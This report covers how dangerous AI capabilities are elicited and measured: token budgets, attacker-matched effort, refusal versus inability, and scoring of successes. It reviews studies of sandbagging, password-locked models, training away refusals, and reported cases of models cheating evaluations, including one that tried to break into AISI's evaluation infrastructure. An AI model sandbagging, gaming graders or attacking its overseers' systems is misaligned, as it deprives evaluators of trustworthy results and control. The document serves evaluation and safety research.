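| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | Mostly the newer ones |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | One or two of six |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | None |
| Capture-the-flag | 71 | No comparison | 50 million | No comparison | Not tested | All ten |
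| The Last Ones | 1 | No comparison | 100 million | No comparison | Not tested | Three of five |

McFadyen and colleagues report large average gains on FrontierMath (11.7 ± 11.0 points) and HLE (11.9 ± 10.4 points) with both kinds of run combined, but the margins are almost as large as the gains. The averages are therefore poor estimates of any one model's gain. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only twelve tasks.

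The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's summary of the research reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. That figure is consistent with the table because it is measured from a much lower starting budget.

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by amounts ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on HLE. Feedback made the biggest difference on HLE, where further answers added 25.2 points when the model was told its earlier answers were wrong and 9.3 when it was not.

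These figures are generous in one respect, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the runs without feedback by their first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. A user with no way to check the answers couldn't have known which one to keep. Feedback is more realistic for computer attacks, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

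McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. On HLE, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. Two evaluators who use the same total budget on the same model but split it differently could therefore report quite different abilities.

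The main evidence for cyber tasks comes from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so with a 10-million-token limit those tasks would all have looked too hard for the models. The 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

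AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, at a little over 5 points each. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per run, while doubling from 50 million takes another 50 million.

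Low token limits understate ability most on long tasks. Across cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs to succeed grows as the time a skilled human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that the best recent models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14.

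Token budgets also affect comparisons between models. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, mainly because they solve harder tasks and do so more consistently. AISI estimated that cyber ability over the past year grew about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps an old token limit for consistency may miss much of the progress.

### Why a rising curve gives only a lower limit

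McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve instead of a single score. For each token budget t, the curve shows the share of runs that succeeded within t tokens. It can't fall as t increases, because a run that succeeded within 5 million tokens also succeeded within 50 million. The last point on the curve is therefore a minimum for the success rate the same set-up would achieve with a larger budget, apart from random variation between runs. If the curve is still rising there, the test hasn't established how much better the model could do.

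To decide whether a curve was still rising, they compared the score y at the budget limit with the score at half that limit:

g = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The result g is the improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and they treated anything below 1 as weak growth. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling added at least 0.3 percentage points. This threshold is low, so "still improving" in the table can mean that a much larger budget would help a lot or only slightly.

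A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the set-up that produced it. A time limit or a cap on turns can flatten the curve of a model that could have made further progress, and the curve might rise again with a different scaffold. On The Last Ones, the curves for both Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the skill to get further, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

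AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete new tasks. It is also working on ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

### Matching the effort to an attacker

An evaluator needs only a lower limit on a model's ability to say that the model can do a task. To say that the model doesn't give attackers a dangerous ability, the evaluator also has to show that the test elicited as much from the model as those attackers could, which requires specifying what kind of attackers they are. AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill in elicitation, their knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers) and their access to computing power.

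*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends writing down the intended attacker and the matching effort before the test starts. Otherwise an evaluator could choose a convenient budget and then look for an attacker who fits it. A test for organised groups could run over several sessions, with the work divided among several people. The paper also warns that tests with trivial budgets may systematically underestimate well-funded attackers.

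Suppose the attacker is a lone criminal with $1,000 and publicly available tools. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so the criminal can afford 11 runs at The Last Ones. AISI's usual ten runs therefore come close to covering what this person could try. A criminal group with $100,000 could afford more than 1,100 runs, or could spend the money on a better scaffold. An evaluator would learn much less about what the group could do from ten runs with a simple scaffold.

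Besides budgets, testers can also compare their labour and skill with the attackers', as Redwood Research suggests. A hundred full-time contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use a model. But they would not outmatch everyone who might work on an open-weight model over several years.

An early protocol from ARC Evals (now METR) says that evaluators should keep working on elicitation as long as another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. It also says that the computing budget should be at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. If a security expert charges $100 an hour, the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones would cost $2,000, so each run should have a budget of at least $4,000, about 47 times the cost of AISI's 100-million-token run. Such spending may be justified, since on MirrorCode, a test in which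 models rebuild existing software, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

Even a well-matched test measures only what a model can do with the methods and prices at the time of testing. ARC Evals therefore recommends adjusting the measured score for improvements that could arrive while the decision is in force. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test every few months and restrict access if the result gets worse. Released parameters can't be taken back, so a developer who releases them needs a larger margin at the start.

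There is no agreed size for this margin. Evaluators could estimate it by running the same model with last year's best scaffold and with this year's, then assuming a similar gain next year. The margin should also account for falling token prices. If the price halves, an attacker can buy twice as many tokens with the same money, and in AISI's illustration each doubling of the token budget adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate.

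### When the model itself is the source of the error

Evaluators who match attackers' elicitation effort can still underestimate a model, because it may perform worse in the test than in use even if nobody is trying to misuse it. Redwood Research therefore distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on what people could achieve by modifying a model or working with it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on what the model might do if something in deployment brings out abilities that the test did not.

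In both cases, the evaluator uses a stand-in for something they don't trust, and the stand-in should be at least as dangerous. A team of skilled testers stands in for human attackers, and a version of the model that the evaluator has prompted or trained to perform as well as possible stands in for the model itself. A company mainly needs the testers if it worries about criminals using its model. If it worries that its own coding agents might insert backdoors into its software, it mainly needs the prompted or trained model, because no outside attacker is involved.

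The two purposes also call for different evidence. For human attackers, the evaluator can compare its own people, money and skill with theirs. For the model, the evaluator has to argue that elicitation has removed any tendency to underperform. A model might underperform deliberately, avoid harmful tasks out of habit, or imitate a human when it could do better. General training in following instructions probably removes a habit that affects many tasks, but it may not remove underperformance on only a few important tasks, which calls for training on those tasks.

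Researchers disagree about how far such training can be relied on. *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats training on examples as good evidence that a model isn't hiding its skill, since the model could not get around it without a sudden and significant jump in capabilities. Redwood Research is less confident, because a model might recognise whether it wrote a piece of text itself, imitate the examples during training, and still underperform when it writes its own answers in the test. Mixing human-written passages into the model's own text during training could make this harder. The disagreement matters a lot for a claim that a model can't do a task, but little once the model has succeeded at it.

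### What companies promise and what the EU asks for

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for and manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company gives reasons to believe its elicitation is thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%. Anthropic and Microsoft, which listed some methods and acknowledged the need to match attackers but gave no quantities, each scored 75%. Five companies scored 0%.

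The frameworks scored lower on accounting for later improvements. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 50% each, for describing how better scaffolds or further training would affect their assessments. Microsoft, for example, committed to retesting its models at least every six months. Seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes, such as a fall in the cost of elicitation. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than it has promised.

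Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to more. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, don't appear on the Commission's list.

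Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. Developers can, for example, change the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, or train the model further. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also says that risk assessments should consider the computing resources that a developer can reasonably foresee being available when people run the model. Signatories can run lighter tests during development that don't have to meet the appendix's standards, but they must complete a full assessment before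 putting the model on the market.

What counts as "state of the art" elicitation changes over time. AISI used 2.5 million tokens per task for its earlier time-horizon estimates and now uses 50 million or more for hard cyber tasks. A company that used the older limit today would have trouble arguing that it had minimised under-elicitation.

### Can there be too much elicitation, or ever enough?

Limiting elicitation to what a named attacker has the resources to do rules out endless retries and training on data the attacker doesn't have. Without a limit, "capable" might seem to lose its meaning, since even the random model would pass with endless retries and an evaluator could teach almost any model a narrow skill.

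Extra effort often stops helping long before a model can do every task. Between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A larger token budget alone would have changed few of those runs.

Others may object that evaluators always do too little, since attackers have more time and some will have tools that don't exist yet. McFadyen and colleagues accept this about their own study, which used one simple scaffold, and call their results a conservative lower limit. The objection holds against any claim that a model "cannot" do a task under any conditions, but it is weaker against a claim about a particular attacker. If the testers had more skill, money and time than a lone criminal, their failure is good evidence that the criminal would fail too, at least with current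 tools.

Tests can also make success easier than it would be in reality, as The Last Ones does by leaving out defenders. An evaluator's elicitation might be weaker than a strong attacker's, while the test as a whole still overstates the danger to a real company. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so an evaluator should report them separately.

Judging whether more effort would have helped requires looking at how the runs failed. ARC Evals recommends reading the record of every run that fell short of the maximum score, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends giving the records to independent reviewers. If a run failed because a tool crashed or the scaffold lost track of earlier work, the evaluator should fix the problem and test again. If the model had working tools and plenty of budget left but kept returning to the same mistaken plan, a larger budget is unlikely to help,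 though a better prompt or further training still might.

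## Separating refusal from inability

The record of a failed run may show that the model refused the task, either in its first reply or after working out what the task was for. Another model that always tries but rarely succeeds might fail just as often.

A *refusal-resistant capability* is a skill that refusal training leaves intact, so the model succeeds reliably once it attempts the task. This is a descriptive label, not an established term. A *low-probability capability* is a skill that the model shows in only a small share of sincere attempts, though better elicitation may raise that share.

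### Two models with the same success rate

If a refusal never counts as a success, the success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Very different models can have the same product, as these two imaginary ones do:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model attempts the task | 2% | 100% |
| Attempts that succeed | 90% | 1.8% |
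| All runs that succeed | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Chance of at least one success in 50 independent runs | About 60% | About 60% |
| Success rate if the model never refused | About 90% | 1.8% |

An evaluator who only counts successes can't tell these models apart, but an attacker would much prefer model A. If someone removes its refusals, it succeeds nine times in ten. Even with its refusals in place, it is cheaper to misuse than model B, because a refusal in the first reply costs almost nothing. If a full attempt costs $85, the price of a long run at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6, each success would cost about $94 with model A and $4,700 with model B.

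The 60% figure for model A assumes that refusals vary randomly between runs. If the model instead always accepted 2% of the possible wordings of the request and always refused the rest, fifty runs with one randomly chosen wording would have only about a 2% chance of producing a success. Fifty runs with different wordings would still have about a 60% chance.

The 90% figure assumes that the attempted runs are representative of the refused ones, which may be false if the model attempts the task only when it looks like an easy exercise. The figure is also hard to estimate from the refusing model alone, because the model attempts the task only once in 50 runs on average. An evaluator would need about 1,000 runs to see 20 attempts.

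Many models will fall between these extremes. A model that attempts the task in 20% of runs and succeeds in 9% of its attempts also has an overall success rate of 1.8%. Removing its refusals would raise the rate to 9%, five times higher but far below 90%.

A model may also start a long task and then refuse partway through. If it has a 2% chance of refusing at each of 32 steps, it gets through all 32 without refusing only 52% of the time. Evaluators need to decide before seeing the results whether to count such runs as attempts, because counting them gives a lower success rate per attempt than discarding them.

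### Reading the transcripts

The simplest way to find refusals is to read the transcripts. Evaluators can use another model to read large numbers of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

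Evaluators also have to decide how to score the refusals they find. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its biology tests to get a conservative upper bound, according to its GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*. Under this rule, model A scores 99.8% and model B still scores 1.8%. The rule keeps evaluators from missing a hidden skill, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. A new model that solves no more questions than the old one will score higher if it refuses more of them, and the post suggests that this explains the few large jumps in Astra's results.

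Half-hearted attempts are harder to classify than refusals. A model that gives up early may be unwilling or unable to finish the task. An evaluator who believes the model is skilled could dismiss every failure as half-hearted and not count it as an attempt. The success rate per attempt would then be 100% regardless of the model's skill.

*Sandbagging*, which means deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, may leave no visible sign. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. The researchers, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to find those two models without knowing the password.

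After 160 person-hours, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It had also trained the harmless models to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious.

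The blue team had also used prompting and *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

This was a hard version of the problem because the red team trained models directly to underperform. A model that has to reason its way to sandbagging might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think such a model could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the evaluators' methods.

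### Testing a helpful-only version

A developer can test a *helpful-only model* instead of looking for refusals in transcripts. This is a version of the model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If it succeeds at a task that the public version refuses, the refusals were hiding a skill. If it tries and fails, the model probably lacks the skill, at least with the elicitation used.

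In July 2026, Anthropic reported how two versions of Claude Opus 5 did on a test of running an online influence campaign. The fully trained version refused, so its results alone could not show whether Opus 5 had the skill. The helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run a campaign autonomously.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, went further and separated training a model to stop refusing from training it to be more skilled. The OpenAI researchers studied gpt-oss-120b before the company released its parameters. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

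Researchers first trained a version of a model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained further versions to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The biology version also learned to use a web browser better.

The two domains gave very different results. On one set of biology questions about creating threats, the original model scored 0.0 because it always refused. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

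In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Training on 264 hacking challenges improved its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the gain could be due to chance. Without hints, every version of the model scored 0% on the simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

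On the professional challenges, gpt-oss was closer to model B than to model A. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to its results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts offline, for instance when searching public code for weaknesses, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

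Several limitations of the study could make the model look weaker than it is. The training data contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws, the scaffold was simple, and the researchers did not add back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The results also come from a 2025 model, so they are weak evidence of what the same training would achieve with a newer one.

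Testing a helpful-only model, one trained not to refuse, can overstate or understate the original model's ability. It can understate it because the training may damage the skill being measured. When Taylor and colleagues' blue team trained its five models not to refuse, refusals fell to almost zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Comparing a model's performance on harmless tasks before and after this training can reveal such damage.

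The training may also remove open refusals but leave hidden underperformance. It did not restore the sandbaggers' performance in the auditing game, although earlier studies had succeeded with training data that was more like the tests. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against explicit refusals could teach a model to hide its underperformance. A helpful-only model's failure is therefore better evidence of inability if its transcripts show a serious attempt.

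### Using a harmless task that needs the same skill

An evaluator without access to a helpful-only version can replace the harmful task with a harmless one. A model that refuses to attack a company's network may agree to solve a hacking puzzle, and one that refuses to discuss a pathogen may help with an ordinary laboratory protocol. Most of Wallace and colleagues' biology tests were harmless substitutes, and gpt-oss refused a substantial share of the questions on only one of their four main tests.

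How useful the result is depends on how similar the tasks are. Harding and Sharadin, whose definition of ability counts only the cases in which a model tries, give the example of Kevin, who is tested on vases from the Yuan dynasty. His results are evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough.

A harmless task may leave out the hardest part of the harmful one. For example, a developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, so that a model is good at general biology but lacks some specific knowledge. Wallace and colleagues tested for this by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which had seen about twice as much biology-related data. After both had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict, so filtering its training data had apparently made little difference.

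A substitute can also make a model look weaker than it is, for example if the puzzle requires a trick that no real attack needs. And success on the substitute doesn't rule out underperformance on the real task. Oak, one of the sandbagging models in the auditing game, underperformed on only one set of tests, which consisted of hacking puzzles.

### Whether a little training is enough

A small amount of training can also help distinguish an existing skill from a missing one. If the success rate jumps after a few examples of good work, the model probably had the skill already. A slow climb over thousands of examples suggests that the training is teaching the skill. Model A might reach 90% after a few examples of compliance, while model B would probably need many more.

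Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They point out that a hidden skill and an absent one can produce exactly the same score before training. Their measure, *excess description length* (EDL), is the amount of useful information that a model takes in from its training examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

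Here n is the number of examples, and ℓᵢ is the surprisal of the correct answer to example i, which is −log₂(p) bits if the model gave that answer a probability of p just before training on the example. A probability of 25%, for instance, gives 2 bits. L is the finished model's average surprisal on new examples. Subtracting n × L leaves only the surprisal that training removed.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and the surprise falls from 2 bits to 0.1 for both. For the first, it drops to 0.1 after one example, so the EDL is 2 + 99 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.1, or 1.9 bits. For the second, it falls in a straight line over the 100 examples, and the EDL is 95 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the second needed 50 times as much information.

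According to Donoway and colleagues, the EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows if the model already has the skill, but may rise for a while if training has to teach it. In experiments on several families of models, *Bits That Count* found that drawing out existing knowledge took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full training.

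A sudden jump can occur without a hidden skill. The model may only have learned the format of the answer, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring surprise only on the answer itself, not the words around it. Teaching can also produce a jump if a task needs several separate pieces of knowledge and the model learns the last one. If there are ten equally common pieces and each example contains one at random, a model needs about 29 examples on average to see them all. A jump after one example is therefore stronger evidence of a hidden skill than a jump after thirty.

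The size of the score increase after training can also mislead. In the auditing game, training on one example raised a harmless model's score on a set of science questions by 10 percentage points, which the blue team mistook for a sign of sandbagging. For Oak, such training would have added about 35 points on the hacking puzzles, but giving Oak the password added only 13, so the training apparently did more than remove the sandbagging.

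A low-probability capability may also produce a jump if model B already executes the right plan well but rarely chooses it. The test separates skills that are easy to bring out from those that are not, but it can't show whether refusal was the obstacle. To determine that, the evaluator still needs to know how often the model tried.

### Models built to hide a skill

These methods are hard to judge on ordinary models because nobody knows what hidden skills a model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore built models whose hidden skills they knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

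On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. Demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered only part of the skill. This is a problem for evaluators when a model can do things no available human or model can demonstrate well.

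Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any demonstrations. This often worked for code but less well for maths, because the locked model was imitating a model that was weak at maths, and so it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. A model that never tries a task would cause the same problem, so if rewards fail to improve its score, the evaluator can't conclude that it lacks the skill.

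Greenblatt and colleagues warned that skills hidden in other ways might be harder to find. In a small experiment, models trained from the start to hide a skill took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models trained to hide it later.

Later researchers built models that hid their skills better. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) found that prompting could recover hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the coding skill of their most resistant model. In the auditing game, a single correct demonstration from the task on which the two sandbaggers were holding back fully restored the performance of both. A demonstration from a different task helped the sandbagger that held back broadly, but not Oak.

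Further training may not be the only reliable way to reveal a hidden skill. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjusted models' internal activity without changing their parameters and recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance across eleven password-locked models. Accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the adjustment passed a threshold, then rose sharply. So if a weak intervention has no effect, a slightly stronger one might still reveal the skill.

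These results are encouraging, but the models tested followed a fairly simple rule for when to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals may be harder to unlock. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reward-based training each left a different internal trace, so a method that works on one kind of sandbagging may need changes before it works on another.

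### How likely a model is to sandbag

Models can underperform on request, and more capable models may be better at it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models first took a general knowledge test normally and were then told to aim for particular lower scores. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more susceptible to these instructions. This shows that they can sandbag, but not that they would do so without being told.

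Other prompts can lead models to underperform without explicitly telling them to, for instance by suggesting that a high score will have bad consequences for the model. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this can happen in models not trained to deceive. On coding tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code. An evaluator who finds such a statement in a transcript should check whether performance fell.

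A very low score on a multiple-choice test can be a sign that someone is hiding what they know. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, and suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake memory problems.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested the idea on small language models that had been told to underperform. They tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), found that one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. This pattern might reveal sandbagging even when the score looks normal for a weak model. But neither sign helps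 much with a long attack, where an incapable model and a sandbagging one can both score zero.

Redwood Research suggests looking at a model's results as a whole. A model that sandbags on only a few tasks may stand out by doing unexpectedly badly at them compared with similar tasks or earlier models. If it sandbags on many tasks, its developer's ordinary efforts to improve it are more likely to remove the sandbagging. This approach is less useful for unfamiliar skills, since nobody knows how well the model should do. Redwood also argued that models at the time could barely reason their way to sandbagging, but that argument weakens as models improve.

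A low score can result from sandbagging, but also from habits such as avoiding harmful tasks or imitating humans. Evaluators don't always need to know which is the cause, because training the model on the task itself can correct all of them. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this as a precaution, since removing sandbagging is easier than proving it was there.

### Whether a refusing system is capable

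Suppose an evaluator has established that a model, like model A, has the skill but that its public version almost always refuses to use it. People can still disagree about whether to call the model capable.

The argument against separating refusal from inability is that people use a product that includes refusal training, content filters and hidden instructions from the developer, not the bare model. If no user can get the product to do a harmful task, calling the model capable of it exaggerates the danger. It also gives the developer no credit for safeguards that work.

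The argument for separating refusal from inability is that safeguards can fail while the model keeps the skill. Someone may find a way around the refusals or steal the model's parameters. Treating refusal as inability would also be circular when a capability threshold requires stronger safeguards. A model that refuses would fall below the threshold because of its safeguards, and its developer could then conclude that it didn't need them.

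Much of this dispute is about whether "capable" describes the model alone or the model together with its safeguards. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, a model might be unable to write malware alone, while inexperienced programmers could write it with the model's help.

Evaluators can avoid the dispute by stating two success rates, one for the model when it tries and one for the deployed system with all safeguards in place. For model A, these rates are 90% and 1.8%.

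Developers already report some results without safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests without safeguards, but about the same with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% without production safeguards on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores are evidence of what the models can do, not of what an ordinary user could get from the public product.

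The claim about the deployed system needs to specify the product and the number of attempts. The same model may behave differently in different products. According to Anthropic, instructions built into claude.ai made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did when developers accessed it directly without them. Model A's 60% chance of at least one success requires 50 attempts, so the chance is much smaller if the company suspends the account after a few refused requests.

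Releasing a model's weights changes what can be claimed about the deployed system, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Wallace and colleagues therefore criticise judging an open-weight model by how often its released version refuses. The refusals may still stop casual users, but for a determined attacker the relevant success rate is about 90% for model A from the day of release, and 1.8% for model B unless the attacker can improve its skill.

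OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore relies on tests of versions that the company modified as an attacker might. After reviewing these tests, the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity, even when trained with OpenAI's own methods. This is a much stronger claim than that the released model refused, but it covers only attackers who can't train the model better than OpenAI did in 2025.

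## Counting successes and judging rare ones

The success rates in the earlier sections count every reported success as real. An automatic grader usually decides whether a run succeeded by looking for one sign of success, such as a *flag*, a secret string that the model should only be able to get by breaking into a system. A model can sometimes produce that sign without having the skill being tested. One false success matters little if the model succeeds in most of its runs, but if it is the only success in a hundred runs, those runs give no evidence that the model "can" do the task.

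### What counts as a success

The most obvious threat is cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute searched its cyber evaluations for rule-breaking and found that every model it checked had sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and tried to use it to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

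The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often each model tried to cheat, using AISI's charts. GPT-5.4 tried most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. These figures count attempts, most of which may not have helped the model. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. Models didn't reliably admit what they had done, so asking them can't replace reading the transcripts.

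Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past evaluations by CAISI and found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a known software vulnerability. Some models cheated on CVE-Bench by overloading the server until it crashed. Both percentages are minimums, since the search may have missed cases. A 4.8% rate of cheated successes matters little if a model succeeds 60% of the time, but it could account for every success of a model that succeeds 2% of the time.

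AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the shortcut works. Hamin and Edelman define it as a solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. Their definition is more useful for counting successes, because whether a success is valid then depends on the claim it is meant to support. For example, overloading a server is good evidence that a model can take the server offline, but no evidence that it can exploit a particular vulnerability.

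Evaluators must also decide how to score the cheated runs. Suppose that 100 runs include 5 genuine successes and 10 cheated ones. The success rate is 15% if evaluators accept the cheating, 5% if they count cheated runs as failures, and 5.6% if they leave those runs out. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have found the intended solution had there been no shortcut. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the runs. The scoring choice matters for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, discussed in the section on thresholds.

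Luck can also produce a success. On Cybench, CAISI found that every model sometimes tried to guess the flag from clues in the task description. None of the guesses was right, because flags are long and unusual, but guessing often works on multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should discount a lucky success only when the same luck would be useless outside the test. Guessing a flag is useless there because real companies have no flags, but guessing an administrator's password would let a model break into a real system.

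Evaluators sometimes help the model, either by accident or deliberately. CAISI found that it had left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that models could read. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave help deliberately in *Beyond Success Rate*, which tested models on investigating a past intrusion using security logs. After each wrong answer, the model gets a hint, which lowers its score if it later answers correctly. For 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers also supplied context from earlier parts of the investigation, which they say makes the exercise closer to follow-up analysis than to starting from nothing. An evaluator who reports a success on such a test should report the help too.

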